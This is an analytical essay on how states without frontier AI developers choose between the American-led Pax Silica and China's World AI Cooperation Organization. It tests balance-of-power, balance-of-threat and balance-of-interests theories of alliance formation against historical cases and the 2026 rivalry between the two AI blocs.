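# Balancing, bandwagoning and balance of interests in states' choice between AI blocs

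## How states take sides, and the two AI blocs

The United States and China have each founded an international AI grouping, and other governments must now decide whether to join one or both. Pax Silica, the American-led group, began in December 2025 and deals mostly with the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 to promote cooperation on AI and its governance. The choice matters a great deal to countries that develop no leading AI of their own. The Associated Press article *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) describes it as a dilemma between the most advanced chips and AI technologies, which are American, and more affordable open-source systems from China.

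Scholars of international relations use *alignment* to mean a state taking sides with another. (AI researchers use the word separately, for making AI systems do what people intend.) States can align through a treaty or, more loosely, through joint statements and shared projects. The classic theories of alignment grew out of the study of war, but neither AI bloc is a military alliance. Stephen Walt and Randall Schweller offer competing explanations of how states choose sides. Walt argues that states mostly side against whichever state looks most dangerous to them, while Schweller argues that the choice depends on whether a state is content with what it has or wants more. Both were responding to an older, simpler idea, the balance of power.

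### Balancing and bandwagoning

No government stands above states, so a state under attack has no police to call and can count only on itself and whatever help others choose to give. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler, which need not bring disorder. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this idea. He argued that all states must look after their own security and differ mainly in how much power they have to do so. Each therefore watches how power is spread among the others. When one state becomes more powerful than the rest, the others cannot be sure that it will leave them alone, whatever its leaders promise.

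States can build up their own strength or combine with others. Waltz called joining the weaker of two coalitions *balancing* and joining the stronger *bandwagoning*.

The word "bandwagon" comes from electoral politics, where politicians join the campaign of whoever seems about to win. Waltz thought this was sensible within a country but dangerous between countries. A politician who loses a party's nomination still lives under the same laws and may get a post from the winner. A state that helps the strongest coalition win has nobody left to help it if the winner then turns on it. Partners in the weaker coalition need a new member more and threaten it less, provided the coalition is strong enough to hold off the other side. Waltz therefore expected states to balance when they are free to choose.

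These definitions refer to power alone, so a state that joins the weaker side in the hope of plunder counts as balancing, and one that joins the stronger side because it fears the weaker counts as bandwagoning. Applying them to AI also requires judging which side is stronger. The United States is clearly ahead on money. The Washington think tank Brookings, in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. China leads in factories, accounting for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Most observers would still call the American side stronger overall, so in Waltz's terms a country that signs up with the United States is bandwagoning and one that signs up with China is balancing.

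A great power's best strategy depends on whether other states more often balance or bandwagon. If they tend to balance, threats push them towards its rival, so it does best to look restrained. If they tend to bandwagon, visible success attracts followers and the loss of one partner may lead others to leave, so it does best to be firm with waverers early. American officials had to act on one of these beliefs in 2026, knowingly or not.

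### What makes a middle power in AI

International relations scholars have no settled definition of a middle power. They have used military and economic capability, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, and what a state calls itself. Writers on AI governance use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that a test of wealth excludes countries whose rules matter, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. The paper instead defines a middle power as a country that has no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at the leading edge, but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models through its market,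 regional influence or regulatory activity. Without a frontier developer, it cannot regulate a model at the point of creation.

Schwab and colleagues take their threshold for "frontier" from a 2025 California law, which sets it at 10^26 computing operations in training. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold on estimated computing power.

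Because the blocs are competing over supply chains, this definition should also include resources. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and is not a large market for AI, but it has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres, and both blocs want it. A middle power is therefore a state that has no frontier developer but has enough market, resources or influence to matter to the states that have one. Japan, Brazil and Kazakhstan all qualify.

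These states all depend on decisions made elsewhere. Brookings gives an example from June 2026 in which no foreign government had a say. A US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the US government lifted the controls.

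### Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The short text, published by the Australian Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), uses noncommittal verbs such as "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The signatories want to work together across the whole supply chain, from mineral refining and energy through semiconductors to frontier models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". They see a need to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Declaration creates no organisation or budget, names no adversary, and does not bar signatories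 from joining other arrangements.

NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* gives a sharper version of the text. It refers to "coercive" dependencies where Australia's version has "excessive" ones, and its signatories seek to build "only trusted" information networks, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". It is unclear which version the seven governments signed. Australia's is probably more accurate, since a government has good reason to report its own commitments correctly. If so, somebody removed, before the ceremony, the wording that pointed most plainly at China. Even the sharper version restricts only the networks members build, so they could still join other organisations.

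Membership grew quickly. Ten countries signed in the week of the second summit, in late June 2026. IANS's *AI security* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, as putting the total at 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from another Washington think tank, gives a total of 25 by August. The European Union counts as one signatory, so these totals need some care.

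At the same June summit, 35 countries signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which concerns policy more than supply chains. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that signatories also agreed to cooperate on research into energy infrastructure and critical minerals, widen access to computing power, and explore exporting AI technology jointly to partner countries. At least ten countries signed this statement without signing the Declaration, which had 25 signatories.

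The benefits to members are less clear. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known site that follows federal agencies, examined public records for its report *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a recipient. Helberg's other examples were an advanced manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines.

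None of this is large compared with the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. The main attraction is probably access to those companies' chips and data centres, and the chance to become one of their suppliers. An under secretary can encourage such deals but cannot sign them on the companies' behalf.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

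China chose a more formal design. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The organisation's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, India and the member states of the European Union did not join.

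Unlike a declaration, an organisation's founding treaty must be ratified. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it, up from 29 members in July. The other 37 had therefore joined an organisation that was still being set up, and signing had so far required little of them.

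The offer to members is aimed at poorer countries. China has promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for participants from the Global South, and plans cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (2026), an opinion piece in the Astana Times, notes that it is unclear whether the places are for full degrees or short courses. According to Chinese sources, China's AI system for forecasting typhoons and other extreme weather already serves more than 30 countries. Members may also gain a voice in setting AI standards, which the Associated Press reports is what Kazakhstan hopes to get by joining. Cheap open-source Chinese models are a weaker reason to join, since anyone can download them without being a member.

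### The State Department's draft letter

The two memberships came into open conflict in August 2026, when Reuters, in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), reported that the United States was preparing to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. Reuters had seen a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, quotes one line from the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." In the draft, the department calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment, more than a "membership subscription", and rules out combining it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

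That condition was new, since the published Declaration contains nothing like it. Recipients already in Pax Silica had to meet it to stay, while the ten or more that had signed only the June statement had to meet it to join. At the time, only Kazakhstan belonged to both blocs.

The draft does not name China. Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover efforts unrelated to China, such as a joint project by Japan, South Korea and European states to build their own AI capacity. This is a fair reading, but it goes further than what American officials were saying. One official, speaking to Reuters, objected to partners that also join a body China set up to promote its own idea of AI.

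It is uncertain whether the department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when or whether it would go out, and the department declined to comment. But the rule soon became public policy. In October the department told the Associated Press that no country could count as a trusted member of Pax Silica if it was also "substantively engaging" in projects built on a rival vision of advanced AI. This test is looser than membership, which lets American officials tolerate a partner that has signed the WAICO agreement and done nothing more, or penalise one that has never signed but works closely with China. The Associated Press still described Kazakhstan as a member of both blocs in late October, more than two months after the Reuters report.

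Chinese officials and state media took the opposite position. China's embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that AI "should not be owned by major countries". *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited observers who called the American demand a zero-sum manoeuvre that was bound to fail. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the tone differs because the United States already has a network of allies, while China has to court third countries to build a coalition.

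Both blocs continued to develop in November. On 15 November, the seven founders of Pax Silica, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration, the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on topics ranging from AI adoption to technology security. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), one of its purposes is to stop the unauthorised transfer of technology. Only ten of about two dozen members signed it, which may mean that an inner circle is forming, or only that the meeting was a retreat for founders.

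An ultimatum like the one in the draft makes sense if middle powers bandwagon, because fear of being left out of the stronger coalition will keep them in line. If they balance, it gives them another reason to look for support elsewhere. WAICO's growth from 29 members to 38 is not enough to show that they are balancing, since a country with no prospect of joining Pax Silica gave up nothing by signing with China. The choices of countries that both sides wanted are better evidence.

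## Balance of threat: siding against the most dangerous state

In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt argues that Germany in the Second World War and the Soviet Union in the Cold War were weaker than the coalitions against them but looked more dangerous. The balance of power alone poorly explains who sided with whom in the Cold War. By Walt's figures, the United States produced about 40% of the world's output in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and the Americans also had the stronger navy and air force. States balancing against power should have sided with Moscow, but most of Western Europe, Turkey and Japan chose Washington. In the Second World War, the defence spending of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exceeded Germany's by roughly 4.5 to 1, so a state balancing only against power had no reason to join them.

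### Walt's definitions and the four sources of threat

Walt set out balance-of-threat theory in a 1985 article and a 1987 book. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes Walt's definitions of balancing as "allying with others against the prevailing threat" and bandwagoning as "alignment with the source of danger". In a later essay, Walt added that a bandwagoning state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate acts by its new ally. His usage differs from Waltz's, so a government that sides with the United States on AI because it fears China is bandwagoning in Waltz's terms but balancing in Walt's.

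Four things make a state threatening. Aggregate power is the total of its resources, including population, wealth and armed forces. Proximity matters because states find it harder to project power over long distances. Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another country's sovereignty or territory at an acceptable cost, so a rich state with an army built for defence has less of it than its wealth suggests. The fourth is how aggressive other governments believe the state's intentions to be. Stuenkel (2013), in *Book review*, sees this emphasis on perception as a criticism of earlier realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and security.

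Walt offers no formula for combining the four components of threat. He wrote that nobody can determine in advance which will matter most in a given case, and *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) quotes this passage before applying the theory to technology. This makes the theory easy to fit to the past, because a historian who already knows which side a country chose can usually find some respect in which the other side looked more threatening. Anyone who wants to forecast with the theory has to rank the components beforehand.

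Walt expected threatened states to balance most of the time. *Walt* (2008), a blogger's notes on the 1985 article, quotes his main reason, which is that a state that allies with a dominant power has to trust in its "continued benevolence". He thought bandwagoning was only somewhat more likely in each of three circumstances. The first is that the state is weak, so it adds little to a defensive coalition and may suffer first if it resists. The second is that it has no credible allies to balance with. The third is that a war is nearly decided, so resisting the winner achieves nothing.

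### The evidence from the Middle East and Southwest Asia

In *The origins of alliances*, Walt used Middle Eastern diplomacy from 1955 to 1979 to test five general hypotheses about why states form alliances. These concerned balancing, bandwagoning, shared ideology, foreign aid and political penetration, in which one state tries to influence another's politics from inside through lobbying, propaganda or sympathetic officials. The region is a good test because both superpowers spent heavily there and governments often changed partners. In the book's introduction, *Exploring Alliance Formation*, Walt reports that balancing was "far more common than bandwagoning". Ideology mattered less than threat, and some ideologies set the states that shared them against each other.

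Walt's 1988 study applied balance-of-threat theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. Iran is the most interesting case because it began by making concessions to the Soviet Union. In 1946 its prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, agreed to an oil deal with Moscow and took three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet, while pro-Soviet rebels held the north. In October he expelled the communists from the cabinet, then moved to retake the north. Washington had offered little beyond a sale of military equipment worth several million dollars. Walt concludes that the Soviet threat drove Iran's policy more than American promises did, although several historians he cites think the American ambassador's private urging was crucial.

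The Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there. Turkey declared it would fight alone if necessary, and later joined NATO. Pakistan looked for outside help mainly because of India. After its 1962 border war with China, India took arms from both superpowers.

In these cases, threatened governments resisted even when help was uncertain, which supports the theory. But Walt classified the decisions himself, knowing how each had turned out. Every country in both regions also faced an external threat throughout, as Schweller points out, so the studies provide little evidence about how a secure state chooses.

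### Why aid buys little loyalty

Walt's work on aid applies most directly to the AI blocs. Both superpowers gave Middle Eastern governments economic and military aid, hoping to win them over, but Walt found that aid by itself had "relatively little impact on alliance choices". A government normally accepts help from a power whose support it already wants, so aid tends to follow alignment. By this reasoning, a country that sees the donor as its main threat will not align with it in return for data centres or training places.

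Walt allowed that aid gives leverage when the supplier has a near-monopoly on something important, when the recipient needs the relationship more than the supplier does, when the supplier cares more about the matter in dispute, and when the supplier's government can freely increase or reduce the supply. Arms in the Cold War seldom met the first condition, because a country refused by one superpower could try the other. Advanced chips come closer to meeting it. Papageorgiou and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the market for advanced processors at around 90%, and American export rules cover many of the chips it makes. The finding about aid therefore applies quite well to money and training, but less reliably to the best chips.

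### The critics and Walt's replies

Robert Kaufman thought that Europe in the 1930s should have been an easy case for Walt's theory, because Hitler gave ample warning of his aims. Yet Britain and France appeased Germany for years and rearmed slowly, which Kaufman attributed to the limits democratic politics places on leaders. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. Schweller finds Walt's reply convincing. Glenn Snyder had already concluded, in *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), that the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support Walt's theory, though he granted that the decade was not typical.

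Walt's reply saves the theory but weakens it. Under his version, states balance only once a threat has become obvious, which in 1939 was very late. A country can likewise become dependent on a foreign AI supplier long before anyone in its government sees it as a danger.

Other critics pointed to domestic politics. Deborah Larson argued that countries in similar positions behave in opposite ways because weak regimes bandwagon to stay in office. Siding with a threatening power can stop that power from subverting the regime, bring in economic help and discourage rivals at home. In Schweller's account, the reply is that Walt counts political cohesion as part of power. A state with an illegitimate government is therefore weak, and Walt already expects weak states to bandwagon more.

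In their study of Egypt from 1962 to 1973, Jack Levy and Michael Barnett argued that Third World leaders form alliances to get resources for use at home as well as for defence. The evidence on aid is the main reply to this argument, but it does not fully refute it, because aid that keeps a government in office may tip a close decision even if it could not have decided it alone.

Steven David called his alternative *omnibalancing*. Leaders of fragile states fear coups and rebellions as well as invasions, so they may appease a foreign power to deal with a worse enemy at home. Schweller answers that such a leader is still balancing against the most dangerous threat. That is true, but it shifts the question from the country's security to the leader's. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because repressive governments have used Chinese technology to monitor their political opponents,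 as Papageorgiou and colleagues note. If a ruler joins a bloc to get such tools, comparing how dangerous China and the United States seem to the country will not explain the choice.

Snyder himself objected to the word "threat". Walt wrote that an imbalance of threat exists when the most threatening side is significantly more dangerous than the next. Threats would then balance when both sides are equally dangerous, which is an odd way to describe a defender. Snyder complained that the term doesn't separate what a state can do from what it is resolved to do. Walt had partly answered this in 1988 by explaining that, of two equally powerful states, the one that seems more aggressive is the greater threat. He admitted that threat is difficult to measure, but said that power is too.

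Walt also softened the choice between balancing and bandwagoning. According to *Alliances, balance, and stability*, he came to treat them as ideal types and advised states to align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. This is sensible advice, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a country with ties to both blocs might be balancing gently or not at all.

### Applying the theory to China's technology

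Papageorgiou and colleagues used Walt's components of threat to study China's progress in AI, 5G networks, quantum computing, chips and related fields, with data and policy decisions from 2017 to 2023. They call this a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a fuller test. They measured aggregate power by research output, patents and market shares. In 2020, for example, China had 15% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity and the United States had 10%. They judged offensive capability by China's policy of civil–military fusion, which channels civilian technology into the armed forces. They judged intentions by covert operations, including 224 espionage incidents between 2000 and 2023 that an American think tank recorded. They considered geographic proximity "obsolete", since a cyberattack can come from anywhere and Chinese firms already supply networks and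 surveillance systems far from China.

Researchers found that Western states responded to China by degrees, a pattern they call gradual balancing. At low intensity, governments coordinate their policies and can still keep a constructive relationship with China. Bans and export controls are stronger measures, and they vary in strictness. The Netherlands, for example, stopped selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines but went on selling older ones. At high intensity, states form arrangements that exclude China, such as the AUKUS partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The Pax Silica Declaration as published is near the low end of this scale, though a rule against joining China's organisation would move it higher.

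The paper's conclusion that balance of threat explains these governments' choices better than balance of power is plausible, because they were resisting China rather than the United States, the stronger of the two. But most of them were already American allies, and Papageorgiou and colleagues concede that a technology agreement may just extend an existing alliance. They answer that some cooperation left the United States out, such as TSMC's plan for an $11 billion chip factory in Germany, but a subsidised factory is weak evidence of an alignment against anyone.

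The paper counts a government's acceptance of American recommendations on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as balancing against China, but it also describes heavy American pressure on those governments. Walt's later definition of bandwagoning includes accommodation to pressure, so a government that banned Huawei mainly to placate Washington was, in a mild way, bandwagoning with the United States. To tell whether a ban was balancing or bandwagoning, one would need to know more than that it happened, including what the government feared at the time and whether it would have acted without the pressure.

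### What counts as distance and attack in AI

The concept of aggregate power applies fairly easily to AI, where it covers money, chips, skilled people and leading models. If power were the only source of threat, middle powers would have more reason to guard against the United States than against China, because the United States is stronger.

Proximity needs more care than Papageorgiou and colleagues give it. Physical distance matters little for a cyberattack or a cloud service, but it still matters for ships and missiles. A country within reach of the Chinese navy is likely to let its fear of that navy influence its decisions about AI. For the technology itself, a better measure of closeness is exposure, meaning how much of a country's computing comes from one supplier and how long it would take to replace that supplier. A ministry that runs on an American company's cloud is close to the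 United States in this sense, wherever it is located.

Offensive capability in AI takes at least three forms. A state can use AI in its own weapons and cyberattacks. It can spy or sabotage through equipment it has sold, which is the usual worry about Huawei. It can also withhold supply. Walt asks whether a state can threaten another's sovereignty at an acceptable cost, which helps to judge how serious a supply cutoff would be. Losing access to a chatbot is an inconvenience, but a government that must change its foreign policy to keep its hospitals and tax offices running has lost some of its sovereignty. The supplier mostly loses sales, so small customers are easier to threaten than large ones.

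A supplier's power to cut a country off also depends on the form in which the country gets its AI. A company can immediately switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Chips already in a customer's data centre keep working, though they age and need replacing. Nobody can recall an open model that users have already downloaded. American firms sell much of their best AI as a hosted service, while China's appeal rests largely on open models, so the United States has the greater power to cut customers off. China has more of this power further up the supply chain. Papageorgiou and colleagues list primary production of gallium, a metal used in some chips, among the fields where China leads.

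### When the supplier is the threat

An ally can harm a state that depends on it by withdrawing support, although alliance theory usually treats that support as protection against threats from others. In the 1970s, the United States placed an arms embargo on Turkey after the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, even though both were members of NATO and Turkey's forces relied on American equipment. Turkey stayed in the alliance but improved its relations with Moscow. India took precautions against its main supplier without waiting for a crisis. It bought most of its imported weapons from the Soviet Union, but *Testing theories of alliance formation* records that it also bought French and Anglo-French aircraft and insisted on producing advanced systems at home.

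An American ally may have similar reasons to guard against Washington in AI. The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed that an American decision, whatever its purpose, could interrupt allies' access too. In Snyder's terms, the suspension was strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of resolve, since the government had not set out to punish allies. A demand that partners give up China's organisation or lose their place in Pax Silica is stronger evidence of resolve, because it makes access depend on obedience.

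An ally worried about losing access to American AI will not necessarily side with China. It may instead build its own computing capacity, pool resources with other middle powers, or keep open Chinese models ready as a fallback. A possible loss of access is also less serious than a possible invasion, so a government that depends on American forces for its defence will probably accept considerable dependence on American AI.

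### A prediction rule

Forecasting with the theory requires ranking the dangers a country faces. A threat of force against its territory or government should rank first, since the results are the hardest to undo. If neither power poses such a threat, the forecast depends on which could do more damage through technology and which has seemed more willing to do it. The theory predicts that a weak country without allies will give in to the threat instead of resisting it.

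| Situation of the middle power | What balance of threat predicts |
|---|---|
| One power threatens it by force, and the other offers credible support | It joins the supporter's bloc and stays out of the other, accepting some dependence |
| One power threatens it by force, it is weak, and nobody offers credible support | It is more likely to join the bloc of the power that threatens it |
| Neither threatens it by force, but it relies on one power's AI and that power has cut off or threatened access | It refuses an exclusive commitment to that supplier and develops alternatives |
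| Neither power looks dangerous | The theory makes no prediction |

Ultimatums provide a good test of Walt's theory, which predicts that a country in the third situation will move away from its supplier after receiving one. If it moves closer despite having workable alternatives, that counts against the theory. The evidence of danger must predate the choice and come from sources such as territorial claims, military deployments, defence papers and past interruptions of supply. Otherwise almost any decision would fit, because an analyst could infer what a government feared from the side it took.

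## Balance of interests: siding for gain

Walt's theory makes no prediction about a country that fears neither side, and many of the middle powers choosing between AI blocs may be in that position. Schweller's 1994 theory covers such countries. He argues that states often take sides to gain something, and that Walt's definitions and choice of cases hid how often they do.

### The argument against Walt

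Walt defines bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. Schweller considers this closer to capitulation, since people jump on a bandwagon because they want to be on it. Walt's definition affects his result because it excludes from his comparison unthreatened states that join the stronger side to share in a conquest.

Walt recognized this motive in 1985, when he wrote that states may bandwagon to appease a dangerous state or to share the spoils of victory. His examples of bandwagoning for spoils included Mussolini's declaration of war on France and the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan in 1945. But Stalin joined that war more for territory and influence than for safety from Japan or the United States, so the Soviet example does not fit a theory in which states respond to threats.

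Walt's cases are all threatened states. Schweller compares them to people in a burning house, an image he borrows from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who observed that nearly everyone in such a house runs for the exit. A harder test of balancing would look for states that balance to protect their long-term security even though nobody directly threatens them.

Walt's finding that balancing prevails therefore follows partly from his definitions and his cases, but also from how states behaved, since threatened states could have given in and most resisted. Schweller argues from a long series of European examples that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest. The examples show that states have often sided with the strong for gain, but without a systematic count they cannot establish how common this was.

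States balance to keep what they have, and they usually bandwagon to gain something new. A state has reason to balance only when it faces a threat, but it can bandwagon without one. Schweller concludes that the true opposite of balancing is the aggression it resists, not bandwagoning.

### Italy's choice and the use of rewards

Italy in the 1930s is the best example. Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, an aim that Germany supported and Britain and France did not. In 1936 Hitler told the Italian foreign minister that any future change in the Mediterranean balance must favour Italy. Contrary to Waltz's reasoning, Mussolini expected more appreciation and freedom as Hitler's junior partner than in the weaker coalition of Britain and France. Fascist admiration for strength also drew him towards Germany.

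Italy's defeat seems to support Waltz's warning against joining the strong. Schweller answers that Italy lost because American entry into the war left it on the weaker side. The reply is fair, but it also shows how much bandwagoning for gain depends on guessing who will win.

Schweller thinks rewards attract followers better than threats do, since a state that joins under duress will leave at the first opportunity. Napoleon used both methods. In 1806 he gave Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg land taken from tiny German states, and the four joined him willingly. The next year he took a third of Prussia's territory and nearly half its subjects, and Prussia later joined the coalition that defeated him in 1813. Some of the German states he had rewarded also changed sides once his defeat looked certain, so rewards did not secure permanent loyalty either.

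This seems to conflict with Walt's finding that aid buys little loyalty, which Schweller cites in Walt's defence. Both could be right, because a recipient usually keeps its aid whoever wins but gets a share of a conquest only if its side wins. The promise of a share therefore gives it a stake in the result.

### The formula and the four types

Schweller describes each state's interests with two quantities. The first, x, is the cost it will pay to extend its values, meaning to gain territory, influence or anything else it prizes. The second, y, is the cost it will pay to defend what it already has. The state's interest is then

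n = x − y

A state is status-quo if the result is negative and revisionist if it is positive. Schweller names four types of state after animals. He gives no numbers, so the 0-to-10 scores below are only illustrative.

| Type | x | y | n | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or leaves another state to bear the cost |
| Lamb | 1 | 1 | 0 | Appeases, follows the apparent winner, or keeps its distance |
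| Jackal | 9 | 7 | 2 | Follows a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | 9 | Takes great risks to expand, and attracts followers |

Lions are satisfied great powers, usually the ones that created the existing order. Lambs are weak, either because they have few resources or because their governments lack support at home. Schweller counts France in the 1930s as a lamb, along with Czechoslovakia, Austria, Romania and Yugoslavia. A lamb that keeps its distance from both sides hopes that the aggressor will exhaust itself, or that stronger states will unite against the aggressor, before the lamb is attacked. Jackals want more but have something to lose, so they wait for a safe opportunity. Wolves, such as Nazi Germany, find their position intolerable and will risk everything to change it.

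The subtraction can give very different states the same score. A strong, ambitious state willing to sacrifice 8 to expand and 8 to defend itself scores 0, the same as the lamb, but it would fight hard for its territory and seize a good chance to gain more, while the lamb would do neither. Reporting x and y separately solves this. Schweller's descriptions of the four types already do so in words, so the fault is more in the formula than in the theory.

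The second gap, which is harder to repair, is that the formula has no term for strength, even though lambs are weak by definition and jackals may be weak too. How much a state is willing to sacrifice for its goals also depends on its resources, so a poor country with great ambitions may look indifferent.

### Four kinds of bandwagoning

In *jackal bandwagoning*, a lesser revisionist state follows a leading one for a share of the gains. When Czechoslovakia was dismembered, Hungary received part of Slovakia in 1938 and Ruthenia in 1939, and in return aligned its foreign policy with Germany's. The leader may not need the follower's help, and often wants only to keep it out of a rival coalition.

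*Piling on* means joining the winning side when the result is already clear, either to claim a share of the gains or to avoid punishment. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but the Allies decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March 1945 could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey declared war on 23 February.

In *wave-of-the-future bandwagoning*, a state joins a side without being bribed or threatened because it believes that side represents what is coming. Many poorer countries saw communism this way during the Cold War, and Schweller thinks the launch of the Sputnik satellite won over more of them than Soviet military pressure could have. In *domino bandwagoning*, an outside event sets off a chain reaction among closely linked countries. Schweller's hopeful example was the 1993 agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation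 Organization, after which Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought agreements of their own.

Schweller says that all these kinds of bandwagoning share the prospect of gain, but some of his examples contradict him. Turkey acted under pressure, and he accepts that lambs often bandwagon out of fear. In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, Carter (2022) tested the behaviour of small states statistically and found that they ally with neighbouring aggressors when they face an external threat, especially during political strife at home. Walt's view that states bandwagon in response to danger therefore still has a good deal of support for weak states, while Schweller's is more convincing for states that are safe enough to compare what each side offers.

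### Satisfied states and a stable system

"Balance of interests" has a second meaning at the level of the whole international system. Schweller argues that stability depends on the relative strength of satisfied and dissatisfied states. If the satisfied states are far stronger, the system is stable even when power is very unequal. If a dissatisfied coalition is stronger, change will come eventually. After 1815, the European great powers all accepted the postwar order and managed it together instead of balancing against one another. Balancing returned with the Crimean War, when France no longer accepted the order.

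In 1994 Schweller expected the great powers to move towards another such arrangement, because they seemed to be agreeing on what an acceptable order looked like. The rivalry between AI blocs in 2026 suggests that the agreement did not last. His theory can describe this as a change in preferences, but it does not explain what caused the change.

### Can anyone measure interests in advance?

The theory is useful for forecasting only if an observer can tell what a state wants before it chooses. This was possible with Italy because Mussolini's designs on the Mediterranean were known before he went to war. When a state's aims are less obvious, an analyst may be tempted to label it a jackal because it joined the stronger side, and then use that label to explain why it joined.

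Vasquez criticises realist research more broadly in *The Power of Power Politics*, expanding an argument from a 1997 article. When evidence went against Waltz's theory, Walt substituted threats for power, and Schweller then added bandwagoning for gain. All three theories are realist, so almost anything a state does now seems to support realism. Vasquez holds that a good revision should predict something new, and that these mostly rename the behaviour that contradicted the original theory.

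Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, replied that history clearly shows states both balancing and bandwagoning, so the useful question is when they do each. He expected bandwagoning from revisionist great powers that face no threat. Vasquez answered that several of Schweller's cases did not meet this condition, since Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain were all under threat when they sided with Napoleon.

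Vasquez's first objection applies to realism as a whole and does little to weaken a comparison of Walt with Schweller, because their theories can make different predictions about the same country. Vasquez's second objection is more damaging, because if threatened and unthreatened states both count as evidence for bandwagoning, the theory no longer clearly predicts when states will bandwagon.

Statistical researchers have often tried to measure states' interests by comparing their lists of allies, on the assumption that two states with similar allies want similar things. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) explains that this method is attractive because alliance data already exist and good alternatives are scarce for the nineteenth century, when intergovernmental organisations were only beginning. But a researcher who infers shared interests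 from an alliance cannot then use them to explain that alliance. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998) quotes William Wohlforth calling the same kind of reasoning about power a "dubious analytical exercise". Inferring interests only from earlier alliances reduces the problem.

The standard similarity score, S, also makes two countries with hardly any allies appear to agree about nearly every other state, because most pairs of states have no alliance. Häge (2011) proposed replacing S with measures that correct for agreement by chance.

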